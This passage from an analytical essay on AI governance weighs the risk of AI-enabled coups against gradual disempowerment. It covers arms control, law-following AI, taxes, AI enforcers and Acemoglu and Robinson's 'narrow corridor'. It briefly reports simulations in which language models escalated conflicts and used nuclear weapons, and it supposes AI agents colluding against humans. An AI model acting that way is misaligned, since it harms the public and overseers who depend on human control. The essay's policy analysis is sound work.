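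Fujimoto and Benz propose that each country insist that its adversaries keep humans in control. They give the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov correctly judged that it was a false alarm, which had been triggered by sunlight reflecting off clouds. The United States was safer because its enemy employed someone who could question the system's warning. Fujimoto and Benz also cite simulations in which language models from 2023 to 2025, acting as national decision-makers, escalated conflicts and occasionally used nuclear weapons. Newer models may behave differently, but the risk of escalation gives governments a selfish reason to want their adversaries to keep humans in control.

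Countries would still have to check that others were complying. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. There is no comparable test for how an AI system will make decisions. Fujimoto and Benz compare AI with biological weapons, which are covered by a treaty that governments have never agreed on a formal way to verify. Fujimoto and Benz attribute this to the number of private companies involved, the spread of research ability around the world, and the peaceful uses of most of the research. All of this applies to AI, and wide access would spread research ability further.

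They suggest testing whether limits on computing hardware for military AI would reduce the danger, because inspectors could measure hardware more easily than behaviour. They acknowledge that many security experts distrust arms control because inspections can reveal weaknesses to an enemy. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads expired in February 2026.

A country can guard against domestic repression without waiting for a treaty. Police forces don't fight foreign armies, so a government can keep its police human without falling behind a military rival. It can also keep the army's robots out of domestic policing, for example by adopting Forethought's proposed ban on autonomous weapons firing on citizens. A determined ruler might break that ban, but that would be harder if human police outnumbered the machines in the capital.

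### Teaching AI to obey the law

80,000 Hours lists training AI to follow the law as one way to stop people from misusing large AI workforces. A law-following system would refuse illegal orders even from its owner, which counters singular loyalty. Following the law does not by itself limit delegation to AI, because a government can obey every law and still run without people.

Law-following AI could, however, make other limits harder to evade. If only a human judge can legally order someone's detention, a law-following police system would refuse to detain anyone without a judge's order. The police could not quietly drop the judge to save time, as a busy organisation might drop a human reviewer.

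A leader with a majority in the legislature can change the law that a law-following AI obeys, and in a constitutional crisis each side claims that the law supports it. If the AI follows the courts' interpretation, a leader has more reason to take over the courts. If it refuses to act whenever the law is unclear, it does nothing to stop any robots that obey the leader. Law-following AI is more useful against an official or an executive who is clearly breaking the law than against a party that is rewriting it.

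### Taxes, shares and slower development

A tax would make delegation more expensive without banning it. In the contest model, a higher tax always raises more money, because rivals spend the same share of the prize whatever the tax rate. With two rivals, raising the tax from 1 to 3 halves delegation, from 0.25 to 0.125, while revenue rises from 0.25 to 0.375. Even a treasury seeking only revenue would therefore choose a high tax. In practice, firms could move their work abroad to avoid the tax. A government that depended on AI companies for most of its income might also stop listening to its citizens, as some oil-funded governments have.

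Shares in AI companies would give citizens an income, but little influence unless the shares carried votes. Even then, citizens could lose that influence by selling to a few rich buyers. Shares may do more to prevent a coup than to slow gradual disempowerment, because broad ownership would leave less wealth in a few hands, and 80,000 Hours expects concentrated wealth to make political power easier to obtain.

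An agreement to slow AI development, like the common rule in Gan's model, would give countries time to introduce the other limits. It would have to cover the models that companies use internally, because delaying only public releases would increase the insiders' lead.

In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre proposes limiting the kind of AI that developers build. He recommends "Tool AI", which people can control and which does not replace them. Such a tool might be highly capable but confined to a narrow task. Employers could still combine several tools to replace a worker, but the systems would be less able to run an organisation by themselves. Aguirre accepts that power concentration remains a concern. Under his plan, anyone who secretly built the forbidden kind of AI would have exclusive access to it.

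### Who would enforce the limits

Someone has to be able to stop a powerful company or ministry from breaking these limits, and an office strong enough to do that could try to seize power itself. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how efforts to control AI could overcorrect and lead to an entrenched totalitarian regime.

One way to reduce this danger is to let the enforcer block new AI systems without giving it a large AI workforce of its own. Such a regulator could obstruct a government but would struggle to replace one. Governments can also divide enforcement between separate bodies. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and reports what it finds, but the United Nations Security Council decides on sanctions. A plotter would then have to control more than one body, although a head of state who appoints the leaders of all of them may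 manage that.

Another idea is to let AI do the enforcing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes "treaty bots", which two countries could both verify and then rely on to enforce an agreement. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes many AI agents that pool their power to restrain any agent that misbehaves. It calls this an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. This fails if one agent is stronger than all the others combined, and the agents might collude against humans.

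A bigger drawback of an AI enforcer is that it adds to the risk of gradual disempowerment by handing another of the state's central functions to AI. It could also be impossible to undo. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that AI-enforced agreements could last indefinitely even if both sides came to regret them.

### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use history to address the enforcer problem. They argue that people are free only where the state and society are both strong, and that freedom lasts while each keeps up with the other. The state must be strong enough to keep order and protect people's rights, and society must be strong enough to restrain the state.

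Bullock and colleagues apply this to AI. Surveillance and automated administration could make the state overwhelmingly strong, producing what Acemoglu and Robinson call a despotic Leviathan. But if AI spreads quickly to individuals and private groups, they could overpower the state and leave an absent Leviathan. The space between these outcomes is narrow because the state and society are always trying to gain power, and new technology can suddenly favour one of them. The right balance also depends on a country's history and culture, so one country cannot simply copy another's institutions.

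On this view, no permanent design will make an enforcer safe, so whenever a government gives its AI regulator a new power, it should also strengthen the regulator's overseers. If the regulator can inspect every data centre, for example, a legislative committee might get its own technical staff and equally strong AI to examine the inspections. Wide access helps when the state is the stronger side, but it can do harm when the state is already losing control. Bullock and colleagues therefore recommend combining technical safeguards, human oversight within automated institutions, and rules that change with the technology.

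*The Shattered Leviathan*, a reply to their paper, argues that the balance depends on people who respond to power and want stability, whereas an apocalyptic cult may want to destroy the state. Strengthening society as a whole does not help against such a group and may arm it, which is another reason to restrict the most dangerous abilities.

The framework can also miss gradual disempowerment. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that factory employment made democracy more likely, because industrial workers could organise mass protests that were hard to suppress. If much of society's strength came from such employment, automation will weaken society even when everyone has AI. People might make up for the loss with AI agents that lobby, sue and campaign for them. The state and society could then remain evenly matched while AI did nearly all the work on both sides. Under the framework,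 such a country would be safely inside the corridor, even though its people had little influence left.

Industrial history offers some hope. Early in the twentieth century, democracies adapted to mass movements by creating social security and formal bargaining between unions and employers, but they had decades to do it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* treats a slow and incompetent government as the default. Hadshar doubts that checks and balances that developed over centuries at human speed will simply carry over to AI. A slowdown in AI development would matter most here, because it would give institutions more time to change.

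### When the two risks still conflict

Even with these limits, some decisions will reduce one risk and increase the other. Publishing the weights of a strong model, for example, would make it harder for a president to disarm his opponents and harder for regulators to control how companies use AI. Weighing such a choice means considering how likely each outcome is, how fast it would happen and whether people could reverse it.

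Nobody has a reliable probability for either a coup or gradual disempowerment. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, whereas some organisations have already begun to delegate a great deal to AI. This makes some loss of human influence more likely than a coup. A complete and permanent loss is much less certain, because people would also have to lose every realistic way of reversing it.

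A coup could succeed within days, although the automation that made it possible might take years and be visible to anyone who looked. Gradual disempowerment would leave more time to respond, but it might never produce an event alarming enough to make people act, and meanwhile they might lose the skills they would need to take back control.

The two risks differ most in how easily people could recover from them. Hadshar's interviewer, Qureshi, noted that totalitarian regimes such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union eventually fell. 80,000 Hours gives reasons why an AI-run dictatorship might not. Its subjects would have no labour to withhold and could not match its forces. AI could go on following the dictator's wishes after his death. And if he ruled the whole world, no foreign power could defeat him. A coup in one country is therefore much less dangerous than a global takeover, which is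 a good reason to have strong AI in several countries. Delegation to AI is fairly easy to reverse in its early stages, when an employer can still hire people who know how to do the work.

This favours preventing coups when the two aims conflict, provided people can still reverse the extra delegation. It does not justify automating the army and police to keep up with rivals, because that would make a coup easier and be hard to undo.

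The two outcomes may also overlap. Hadshar described to Qureshi a future United States much like the comfortable democracy that Kulveit and colleagues imagine, except that a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Political parties use AI from big technology companies to choose their candidates. Nobody has staged a coup, but power is both concentrated and beyond most people's reach.

### Whether a competitive world would be better

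Preferring to prevent coups makes sense only if a world with many powerful actors is better than a world with one, and there is a serious case that it may not be. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how countries that take risks or ignore ethical limits could grow faster, and more careful countries would then have to lower their standards or fall behind. This competition could lead to a future that nobody chose and nobody has the power to change.

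Spreading power might not protect public debate either. People have corrected moral mistakes partly by arguing with each other. A dictator could silence that debate, but highly persuasive AI could also drown it out in a world of many competing companies and governments.

A single ruler, however, could decide to stop the race and keep people in important jobs. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a ruler with nothing to fear would have less reason to persecute anyone and might share enormous wealth with everyone. Past dictators had to outmanoeuvre many rivals, which favoured ruthless people. Someone who seized power with AI might instead succeed through technical foresight, and so be no crueller than average.

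80,000 Hours does not find the hopeful view of dictatorship very convincing. People willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and a ruler whom nobody can remove has no reason to keep inconvenient promises. Even a kind ruler would impose a narrower range of values than a divided world would have. He could stop the race, but he could also replace everyone with AI, and nobody could make him reconsider.

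How the two worlds compare therefore depends largely on whether limits on delegation work. If they all fail, a competitive world could leave most people as powerless as a dictatorship would, and spreading AI would help mainly in the years before that happened. If they work even partly, people in a competitive world would keep some ability to notice and correct mistakes.
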